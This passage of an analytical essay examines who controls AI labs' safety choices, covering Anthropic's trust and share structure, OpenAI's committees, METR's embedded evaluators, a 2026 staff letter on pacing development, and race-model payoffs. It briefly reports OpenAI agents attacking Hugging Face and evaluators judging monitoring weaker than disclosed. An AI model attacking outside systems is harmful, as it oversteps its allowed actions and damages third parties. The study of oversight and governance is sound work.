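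A better test would be a release that the committee delayed against the chief executive's wishes while a competitor was close behind. If the delay held and staff and investors tolerated it, the foundation's control would look real. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their reports may help outsiders judge how safe the models are. To learn who chose that level of safety, outsiders would also need records of what the committee asked for and how the executives responded.

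## Anthropic: a safety trust and a stock market listing

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. They too needed investors' money but did not want investors to set the company's aims, so in 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its members are a small group of outsiders who own no shares in the company and choose most of its directors. The trust is an attempt at credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe even though different people may later be in charge. If it works, someone modeling an AI race can assign Anthropic one fixed set of preferences, however much new capital comes in.

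Like OpenAI Group, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that makes directors answerable only to shareholders. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic gave this as its reason for adding the trust.

### The trustees and the directors they choose

The trust has five seats, one of them empty. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

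According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), trustees appoint new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and can renew them without limit. They hold no equity, so they would lose no money if a product were delayed, whereas OpenAI's foundation would lose billions on paper.

A body that picks its own successors can keep the same aims only if each generation chooses people who think alike. Turnover has been quick. Of the five trustees of 2023, only Shah remains, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whom Anthropic introduced as a trustee in January 2026, had left by October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The current membership supports his view, since none of the four trustees is known mainly for work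 on AI risk. The first five included Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The trustees can elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In early October 2026 they had filled only three of those seats, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. The fourth had been vacant since Jay Kreps resigned in May. The other directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive, his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The board could therefore split three to three, and *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a writer using the name loops (2026), concludes from the company's charter that the chief executive breaks ties. While the seat was vacant, the trustees' choices did not make up a majority of the board, though the trustees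 could have changed that by filling it.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) says the trust can stop company decisions. Both can be right if the trust stops a decision by getting four directors to vote against it. But directors owe their duties to the company and don't take orders from the trustees, who can only persuade or replace them. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

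### What changed with the listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. It sold about $81 billion of stock to the public and another $26 billion privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft. The company now has five kinds of share:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
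| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

The founders' special share is the largest change. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes. The share lets the founders elect the three directors the trust doesn't choose, although they together own only about a tenth of the company, based on Lichtenberg's figure of roughly 240 million shares each. Anthropic told buyers of ordinary shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote.

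If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share follows the split among Class A holders, which would give outside investors the deciding votes on general matters. The founders' share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. After that, the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer would then need several years to replace all the shareholder-elected directors, and would still face the trust's four directors.

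Anthropic therefore has two groups in charge, the trustees and the founders, and investors have little say over either. A modeller can ignore the difference between them while they agree, as they appear to have done so far. The listing gives the founders' preferences more weight today and the trustees' more weight after the founders leave. A model that runs over decades would need a date at which control passes from the founders to the trustees.

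### Who could overrule the trust

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued before the listing that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't published the details. In its 2023 explanation, Anthropic had said only that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust without the trustees' consent.

The secrecy has ended. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic attached the trust and founder agreements to its stock market filing. The trust can still be overruled, though this no longer depends on outside investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company, but their Class N shares give them no say in overruling the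 trust.

At OpenAI in 2023, a chief executive backed by nearly all the staff defeated a board that had the legal right to dismiss him. Anthropic's rules give a similar coalition a formal vote. The founders and staff own stock that could lose value if the trust held back a product. At the offer price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost each of them $2 billion on paper, or $400 million excluding the 80 per cent they have pledged to give away. Staff who joined Anthropic for its safety mission might still side with the trustees, in which case the requirement for staff support would protect the trust. Employees who leave for a competitor lose their voting stock, so rivals can't acquire these votes by hiring them.

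### What Anthropic told investors about safety and revenue

Anthropic told investors on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that opened the sale, that its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors may lawfully give revenue some weight when they decide on safety, while OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission.

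Outsiders also have little means of enforcing the balance, because Delaware law allows suits over it by shareholders but not by other people whom an AI system might harm. The listing made such suits easier to bring. Shareholders need 2 per cent of a private benefit corporation's stock to sue, but $2 million of stock is enough if the company is listed. However, a shareholder may sue because they want the company to be less cautious.

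Anthropic told investors in its filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might improve faster than it could develop matching safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, sets these warnings beside the company's admission that its success depends largely on having the best models. Mowshowitz found the filing less candid about Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which he thinks the company played down.

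In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled the company a national security risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, an appeals panel upheld the label in September, and the company warned investors that the fight could put customers off. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up sales over a principle, but it is no evidence about the trust, since the executives took this stand themselves and nobody had to overrule them.

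Besides votes, Anthropic faces pressure from its financial commitments. It has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and about $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Google can tie some of its financing to revenue targets, so a pause that reduced sales could also reduce the money available to pay for chips. But the sale of shares eased this pressure. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the offering at $131 billion, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the sale. Together these would cover three and a half years of computing bills at the coming year's rate, even with no revenue. The bills will probably rise, and Anthropic must also pay salaries, but lack of money would be a weak reason to refuse a delay of a few months.

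### The promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted AI models into safety levels according to how dangerous their abilities were and set out the protections each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models grew more capable faster than it could build the protections, it would pause training or delay release until it caught up. The promise didn't depend on what competitors did, except in an extreme emergency.

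The October 2024 version kept the pause but loosened that condition. Anthropic could lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a danger threshold without similar protections, on the ground that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In February 2026, version 3 dropped the promise to pause alone. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and kept a delay mainly for when Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also added published safety goals and regular risk reports.

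Anthropic's reasons included that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done less than it had hoped, and that no single company could provide some of the strongest protections alone. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped alone.

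The board must consult the trust before approving changes to the policy, but the trustees cannot veto them. The trust's directors also lacked a majority when version 3 came out, so they could not have outvoted the other directors on the biggest change to the company's main safety promise. They gained a majority in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Narasimhan's appointment.

A lab with constant preferences could have made the first promise and later withdrawn it, so the change does not by itself show that the company's values gave way to commercial pressure. With the numbers used earlier for the RAND model, a lab gets 6 from restraint and 5 from accelerating if its rival holds back, but 1 from restraint and 3 from accelerating if its rival accelerates. A lab that stops expecting restraint from others should then stop offering it, even if its goals have not changed.

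This defence assumes that the shared harm is the same whether one lab accelerates or two. If Anthropic's restraint alone reduced that harm from 3 to less than 1, Anthropic should hold back even if its rival raced. Nobody knows how much harm would remain, and people who profit from continuing have a reason to estimate it high.

The new policy may support cooperation nearly as well as the old one, because a promise to slow down if others do is the right commitment in a trust dilemma. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide effort, and Amodei signed the 2026 staff statement asking for a way to slow down together. If no such effort comes, Anthropic's safety level in a race model should now be lower than the 2023 policy implied.

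### METR's staff inside the company

In October 2026 Anthropic added an outside check by giving six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside banks. Under the terms described in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

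The comparison with bank examiners slightly overstates METR's power. A bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change, but when METR reports a problem, the company's directors and executives decide what to do about it.

Publication can still matter. In a review that same month, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested, which outsiders would have had trouble finding out. The trustees, who have no staff role in the company, might also learn from such reports what the executives hadn't told them. OpenAI's old directors said they lacked that kind of information.

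### Would the trust overrule management?

On a favourable reading, Anthropic has stable goals that give safety real weight. Investors can't remove the trustees, the trust kept its seats through the largest share sale on record, and the company accepted a costly fight with its own government. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with taking bold stands at substantial cost but considers its safety culture still inadequate.

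The trust has never publicly overruled management, so sceptics say nobody knows what it would do. But the lack of a public clash is only weak evidence that the trust is powerless, because executives who expect its directors to object may drop a plan before it reaches a vote. Suppose a strong trust would have had a 10 per cent chance of a public clash by now, and a powerless one no chance. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now put the chance of a strong trust at 47 per cent. The better reason for doubt is that the trust had no working majority for most of its existence.

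For now, the sceptics have the stronger case about the trust itself. Anthropic does have a record of caution, but its founders could have been just as cautious without a trust.

A clash over a valuable release would show which reading is right, as it would for OpenAI's safety committee. Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trust's directors vote to wait for more safety work. If the delay holds until that work is done, the trust has shaped the company's goals. If the founders and employees vote to override the trust, or the trustees back down under threat of that vote, Anthropic's preferences are those of its founders and staff. The public might learn of such a clash, because the trust contributes a commentary to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to repeat every year, and a listed company must report within four business days when a director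 resigns over a disagreement.

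## Employees who asked for a brake on AI development in 2026

Anthropic's employees have a formal say in overruling its safety trust, but most people who build AI can influence their company only by persuading, protesting or threatening to leave. In July 2026, more than a thousand of them tried persuasion by appealing to the US government.

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. The signers wrote that the leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't ask any company to slow down yet, so people who thought the current pace was fine could still sign if they wanted the option of slowing down later.

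Nate Soares of MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence extremely dangerous, thought the wording still understated the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but thought the word "stop" would have kept many people from signing.

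### Who signed

On the first day, 1,134 people signed the open letter asking the US government for a way to slow AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. A copy of that day's list, saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 867 gave their names and 267 stayed anonymous. The total reached 1,273 two days later, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

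| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Share of all signatures | Approximate share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The last column comes from Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes. Trask used a slightly later count of signatures and took staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google figure is probably too high, because Trask seems to have compared signers from all of Google with the staff of Google DeepMind alone.

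About 4 per cent of the staff at the three largest companies had signed, but senior people were much more likely to. The signers included Dario Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and OpenAI's chief research officer and head of safety. Altman, Brockman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had not signed. Sutskever, who now works at Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August. Mowshowitz noticed that Musk's xAI was missing from the list at first, but Le360 counted some xAI employees among the signers by 30 July.

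OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement despite Altman's absence, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. This makes it hard to read the statement as a revolt by cautious staff against ambitious managers. OpenAI had also signed a letter, organised by Microsoft a few days earlier, defending models that anyone can download. The two positions are compatible, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded is hard to include in any later slowdown.

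The signers disagreed with each other too. In comments beside their names, one OpenAI researcher feared every future without a negotiated slowdown soon, while an Anthropic employee thought the current pace wasn't yet dangerous. Another OpenAI employee wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. A modeller who splits a lab into managers and staff would therefore still treat a divided group as one player.

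### Why employees of rival labs asked together

The signers explained that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The RAND model can show this pressure in numbers. If the payoffs are the same as in the earlier example, but the shared cost of acceleration is 1 instead of 3, two labs that hold back get 6 each, and two that accelerate get 5 each. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma and end up with 5 each when they could have had 6.

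If a government could detect and punish acceleration, a penalty between 1 and 2 would make a lab hold back when it expects its rival to hold back, but not when it expects its rival to accelerate. A penalty above 2 would make both labs hold back whatever they expect. Owners, managers and researchers could all want this penalty while refusing to slow down without it. A race model that treats each lab as one player therefore predicts the joint request quite well.

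The labs could make a deal among themselves, but each would have to trust the others to keep it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to experts, the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to every company at once and allow someone to verify a slowdown. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed, mentioned antitrust law as another obstacle. Competitors who agree to delay their products can look like a cartel.

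Signing in public may also have helped. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. If restraint is stable only when each lab expects it from the other, a public list of worried employees at both labs makes that expectation more reasonable. But signing is easy, and a signature doesn't commit the signer's employer to anything.

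A less flattering explanation for the employees' request is that a limit on the most advanced AI could protect the companies already in front. One OpenAI signer called his endorsement conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies bend rules to their advantage. The statement doesn't specify any rules, so there is little basis for judging whether they would have this effect.

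It was unclear whether the government would respond. One reader told Mowshowitz that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as the OpenAI staff's letter had in 2023, and that Washington did not want to give international bodies control over a key military technology. In September, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) instead called on the labs to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify, because AI would probably advance faster than governments could act.

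### What gives staff power and what weakens it

A lab depends on people whose skills are scarce. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first stage of training at Anthropic, signed the statement, and replacing him could take months that a lab in a close race can't spare. If a whole team threatened to leave over an unsafe release, management might delay the release rather than lose the team.

Employees also know things that outsiders don't. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a letter published in 2024, in which eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind asked for more freedom to warn the public. According to The Spokesman-Review, they argued that without government oversight, AI workers were among the "few people" who could hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking. OpenAI replied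 that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial.

Unvested shares can weaken an employee's threat to leave. Suppose a researcher will receive $2 million of shares if she stays another two years. If she resigned alone now, she would give up all of it and might delay the next model by only a few days or not at all. A hundred colleagues who resigned together could delay it much longer, but each would prefer to stay while the others resigned.

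AI is also taking over some of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

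Mowshowitz expects employees to lose their leverage over time and urges them to use it soon. The prediction seems right for most of them. The few who direct the AI systems may become harder to replace for a while, but a company can keep ten key people loyal more easily than a thousand.

### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

OpenAI had already lost many of its most worried employees. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling advanced AI, resigned in May 2024 after long disagreement with its leaders over priorities. He complained that safety culture had lost out to "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). That month, OpenAI set up a safety committee that included Altman. Leike signed the 2026 statement as an employee of Anthropic.

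In August 2024, Fortune described an exodus of safety researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left, suspected that many of the others shared his belief that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI but not ready for it. He also spoke of a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research about the risks, and said the communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what they could publish.

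These departures made a dispute inside OpenAI public, but there is little sign that they slowed the company down, as it kept raising money and releasing models. They may have made the attorneys general who later negotiated with OpenAI more suspicious, which would be an indirect success for the people who left.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. Wang was a program manager. All three had signed the July statement, but their signatures are an unlikely reason for the dismissals because OpenAI had endorsed it.

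OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the alleged misconduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

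The three gave different accounts of why OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was because of how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company accused her of getting into an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni, who worked with other companies to ensure AI systems could still be monitored, believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

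In a letter published on 8 October, the dismissed employees denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and had left colleagues afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end METR's work or restrict outside auditors. In November, however, OpenAI agreed to admit METR and three other organisations as assessors, although it can redact confidential information from their reports.

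Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whose account of the dismissals is right, but the claim of a chilling effect doesn't entirely depend on that. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for all three dismissals and kept them confidential, a researcher who works with outside auditors wouldn't know which conversations were safe and might say less as a precaution. On the other hand, a company that never punished people for mishandling secrets would find it harder to let auditors in at all. The three dismissed employees offer their colleagues' fear as evidence, but they are hardly neutral witnesses. Records of how many concerns staff raised before and after October would be better evidence.

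Employees' reluctance to raise concerns matters in a race model even if no one resigns, because managers who don't hear about problems may not get the safety level they chose.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman, the two OpenAI leaders missing from the July list, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. Labs would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up in capability, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than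 surrender human control, and that even a perfectly aligned AI might be impossible to control if it was far beyond human understanding.

A limit needs a measurement, and eight days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and a lower loss usually means a stronger model. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures even though they would help competitors see where it stood. He thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

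Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but did not think loss was a sufficient measure. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code by trial and feedback. Kaplan argued that a limit on loss alone would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning. A lab could stop just short of the limit in the first stage and use the computing power it saved for the second.

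Pachocki and Kaplan had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and they were now working on the kind of tool it had asked the government to support. Their disagreement was mostly about facts, so better measurements might settle it. But each lab has a reason to prefer a metric that restricts its rivals more than itself.

As Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea, each lab could adopt the common limits on its own and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. In the RAND example, such promises can be enough if the labs rate the shared harm from a race above 2, because each lab can then use published figures to check that the other is holding back. Below 2, the promises need an outside penalty. The executives' statements suggest they think the harm would be great, but they could say the same thing hoping that only their rivals would slow down.

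### Do safety staff slow a lab or make it look careful?

If safety staff slow a lab, there should be cases where they delayed something valuable, but the clearest slowdowns of 2026 had other causes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Nolan adds that US officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, and that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Safety staff probably influenced OpenAI's response to the attack, but OpenAI did not pause until its agents had attacked another company.

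Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He had more influence than a safety researcher, but he too was worried about a pace that his own company helped to set.

The other view is that safety staff mainly give a lab credibility with customers, regulators and recruits. Platformer noted that Meta, Google and Twitter had hired idealistic people to build safeguards in response to worries about harm. A lab that employs well-known safety researchers can point to them as proof that it takes the danger seriously, whether or not it follows their advice. Endorsing the July statement similarly allowed OpenAI to appear cautious without delaying any model.

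The view that safety researchers lend a lab their good name has more support than the claim that they slow it down, but it can't be the whole explanation. If researchers lend a company their good name, they can also withdraw it by resigning, so a company that values it has some reason to listen to them. However, OpenAI's record after 2024 suggests that it could withstand the consequences of ignoring them. Small delays are also hard for outsiders to see, since a lab rarely announces that a researcher asked for another week of tests and got it.

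Safety work may speed a lab up. Mowshowitz thinks spending more on it would serve labs' own interests, because customers would use AI more widely if they could rely on it. If so, managers could hire many safety researchers without wanting to slow down.

### Race models in which staff resist or leave

In the earlier example of two labs with a shared cost of 1, staff could reduce their employer's payoff from acceleration by refusing work, resigning or warning the public. The result depends on how large this reduction is and whether it affects one lab or both.

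| Cost that staff impose on acceleration | Staff resist at one lab | Staff resist at both labs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Both labs accelerate | Mutual restraint and a race are both stable |
| 2.5 | That lab holds back and its rival accelerates | Both labs hold back |

Resistance at only one lab fails in both rows. When the cost is 1.5, the lab races anyway and is worse off. When the cost is 2.5, the lab holds back and its chance of coming first drops from one half to one quarter, but the shared harm still occurs because its rival accelerates. Resistance at both labs can stop the race, so employees who want to slow AI down have good reason to organise across companies. The signers did this, although they asked for a brake and did not threaten anyone.

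In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, staff resistance at one lab achieves most of the benefit of resistance at both. In a two-lab race with µ = 1 and enmity 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent without resistance. If resistance imposes a penalty of 0.1 × (1 − s) on a lab with safety level s, a lab that drops every precaution loses a tenth of what winning is worth. When staff resist at both labs, each lab's safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 per cent. When they resist at only one, that lab chooses about 0.59, its rival chooses 0.55 and the risk is 43 per cent. The risk falls this far because labs can adjust their precautions by small amounts and the rival can take more care against a slower competitor. In the RAND model, each lab has only two speeds, and the rival gains by choosing the faster one whatever its competitor does. Protest at one lab is therefore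 more promising when it concerns the amount of testing than when it concerns whether to race at all.

Staff who leave for a rival change both labs. Suppose a careful lab's AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, a less careful lab's has a 50 per cent chance, and each lab is equally likely to win. The chance of a good outcome is then 65 per cent. If several cautious researchers leave the less careful lab for the careful one and raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent, their move helps only if the chance that the less careful lab's AI would be safe stays above about 43 per cent. If that chance drops to 40 per cent, the chance of a good outcome falls to 64 per cent. In this model, Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic could have helped or hurt, depending on how much he could still have changed at OpenAI.

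Employees who leave to start their own lab, as Anthropic's founders did, also add a competitor. In the basic version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, adding a third lab with the same enmity as the other two raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 per cent. Founders who are more careful than their old colleagues could offset some of that rise.

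## The dispute inside the US government over selling Nvidia chips to China

The employees who wanted to slow AI development took their request to the US government, but officials in Washington also disagree about AI, most openly over whether Nvidia may sell its advanced AI chips to China. More chips raise China's capability (c in the model of Armstrong and colleagues), so a two-player model would treat each sale as an American decision to strengthen a rival. According to unnamed officials, President Trump approved action against suspected chip smugglers three times in 2026, but his Commerce Department held back.

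### How the government decides on a chip licence

Since October 2022, US export controls have required companies to get a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security receives the applications and sends them to the State, Defense and Energy departments, which have 30 days to recommend approval or denial.

An executive order from 1995 sets out what happens when the departments disagree. The case goes to a committee whose chair, a Commerce appointee, hears every department and then decides alone. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, which decides by majority vote. It can then appeal to a board of cabinet secretaries, which also decides by majority vote, and finally to the president. Commerce can therefore be overruled, but only if another department appeals,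 and senior officials have time to contest only a few cases.

A different committee controls the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American goods. Its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. For many listed companies, officials apply a presumption of denial, meaning they refuse a licence unless there is a strong reason to grant it.

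Congress writes the laws that authorize export controls, most recently the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can question officials and change the law, but it doesn't vote on individual licences.

### The H20, the H200 and the rule of November 2026

American policy on chip sales to China has changed direction several times since early 2025.

| Date | Decision | Chinese access to chips |
|---|---|---|
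| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | It tells Nvidia that it will grant the licences | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump approves sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| 16 November 2026 | Commerce announces limits on chips for overseas data centres | Tighter |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed and six other firms | Tighter |

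Nvidia designed the H20 for China, with performance just low enough to fall outside the 2023 export limits. When the US government restricted the H20 too, the company took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips it could no longer sell. The government reversed itself three months later, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

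The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though a generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell chips. Trump approved sales of the H200 to China after intense lobbying by Huang, and Nvidia agreed to give the government 25 per cent of those sales, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). The payment raised a legal problem because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Reveals Trump Negotiated Payment for China Chip Sales* (The Intellectualist, 2026) reports that Tim Teter, Nvidia's top lawyer, warned the company that a direct payment had no legal basis, and that the administration then devised a 25 per cent tariff. It also quotes Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, as saying that Teter told investigators Trump had personally negotiated the government's share with Huang.

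After Trump's approval, the bureau still had to decide on each licence. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November 2026 that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who oversees the bureau, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals. It cited three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said he sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections. Few sales followed because Beijing held back its own approvals, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed chips of this family to China. The report is therefore better evidence of Kessler's aims than of how many chips China received.

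Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting time on them in Southeast Asian data centres. The rule of 16 November is meant to stop companies based in countries under US arms embargoes, including China, from training advanced models this way. It also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had judged that chips sold to these five countries were unusually likely to end up elsewhere. Companies with deals in progress had 90 days to get the licences, and Commerce skipped the usual period for public comment.

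These reversals don't prove the government was divided. A united government could sell China older chips for a fee and still block the newest ones from reaching it indirectly. It could also change its policy as it learned more about smuggling.

### Nvidia's argument for selling

Nvidia argues that selling weaker chips to China serves American security, because Chinese companies that can buy American chips have less reason to develop their own and will stay dependent on the United States. Opponents reply that the chips help China's AI companies and armed forces now.

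Much of this disagreement is about facts. Suppose a year of sales gives China 30 extra units of computing power at once, but slows the growth of its own chipmakers so that they supply 10 fewer units in each later year. China would have more computing power than it would have had without the sales for the first three years, and less after that. The sales would hurt the United States if the AI that matters most arrives within three years, but help it if that AI takes ten. Two officials who both want America to win could therefore disagree about the sales because one expects powerful AI sooner.

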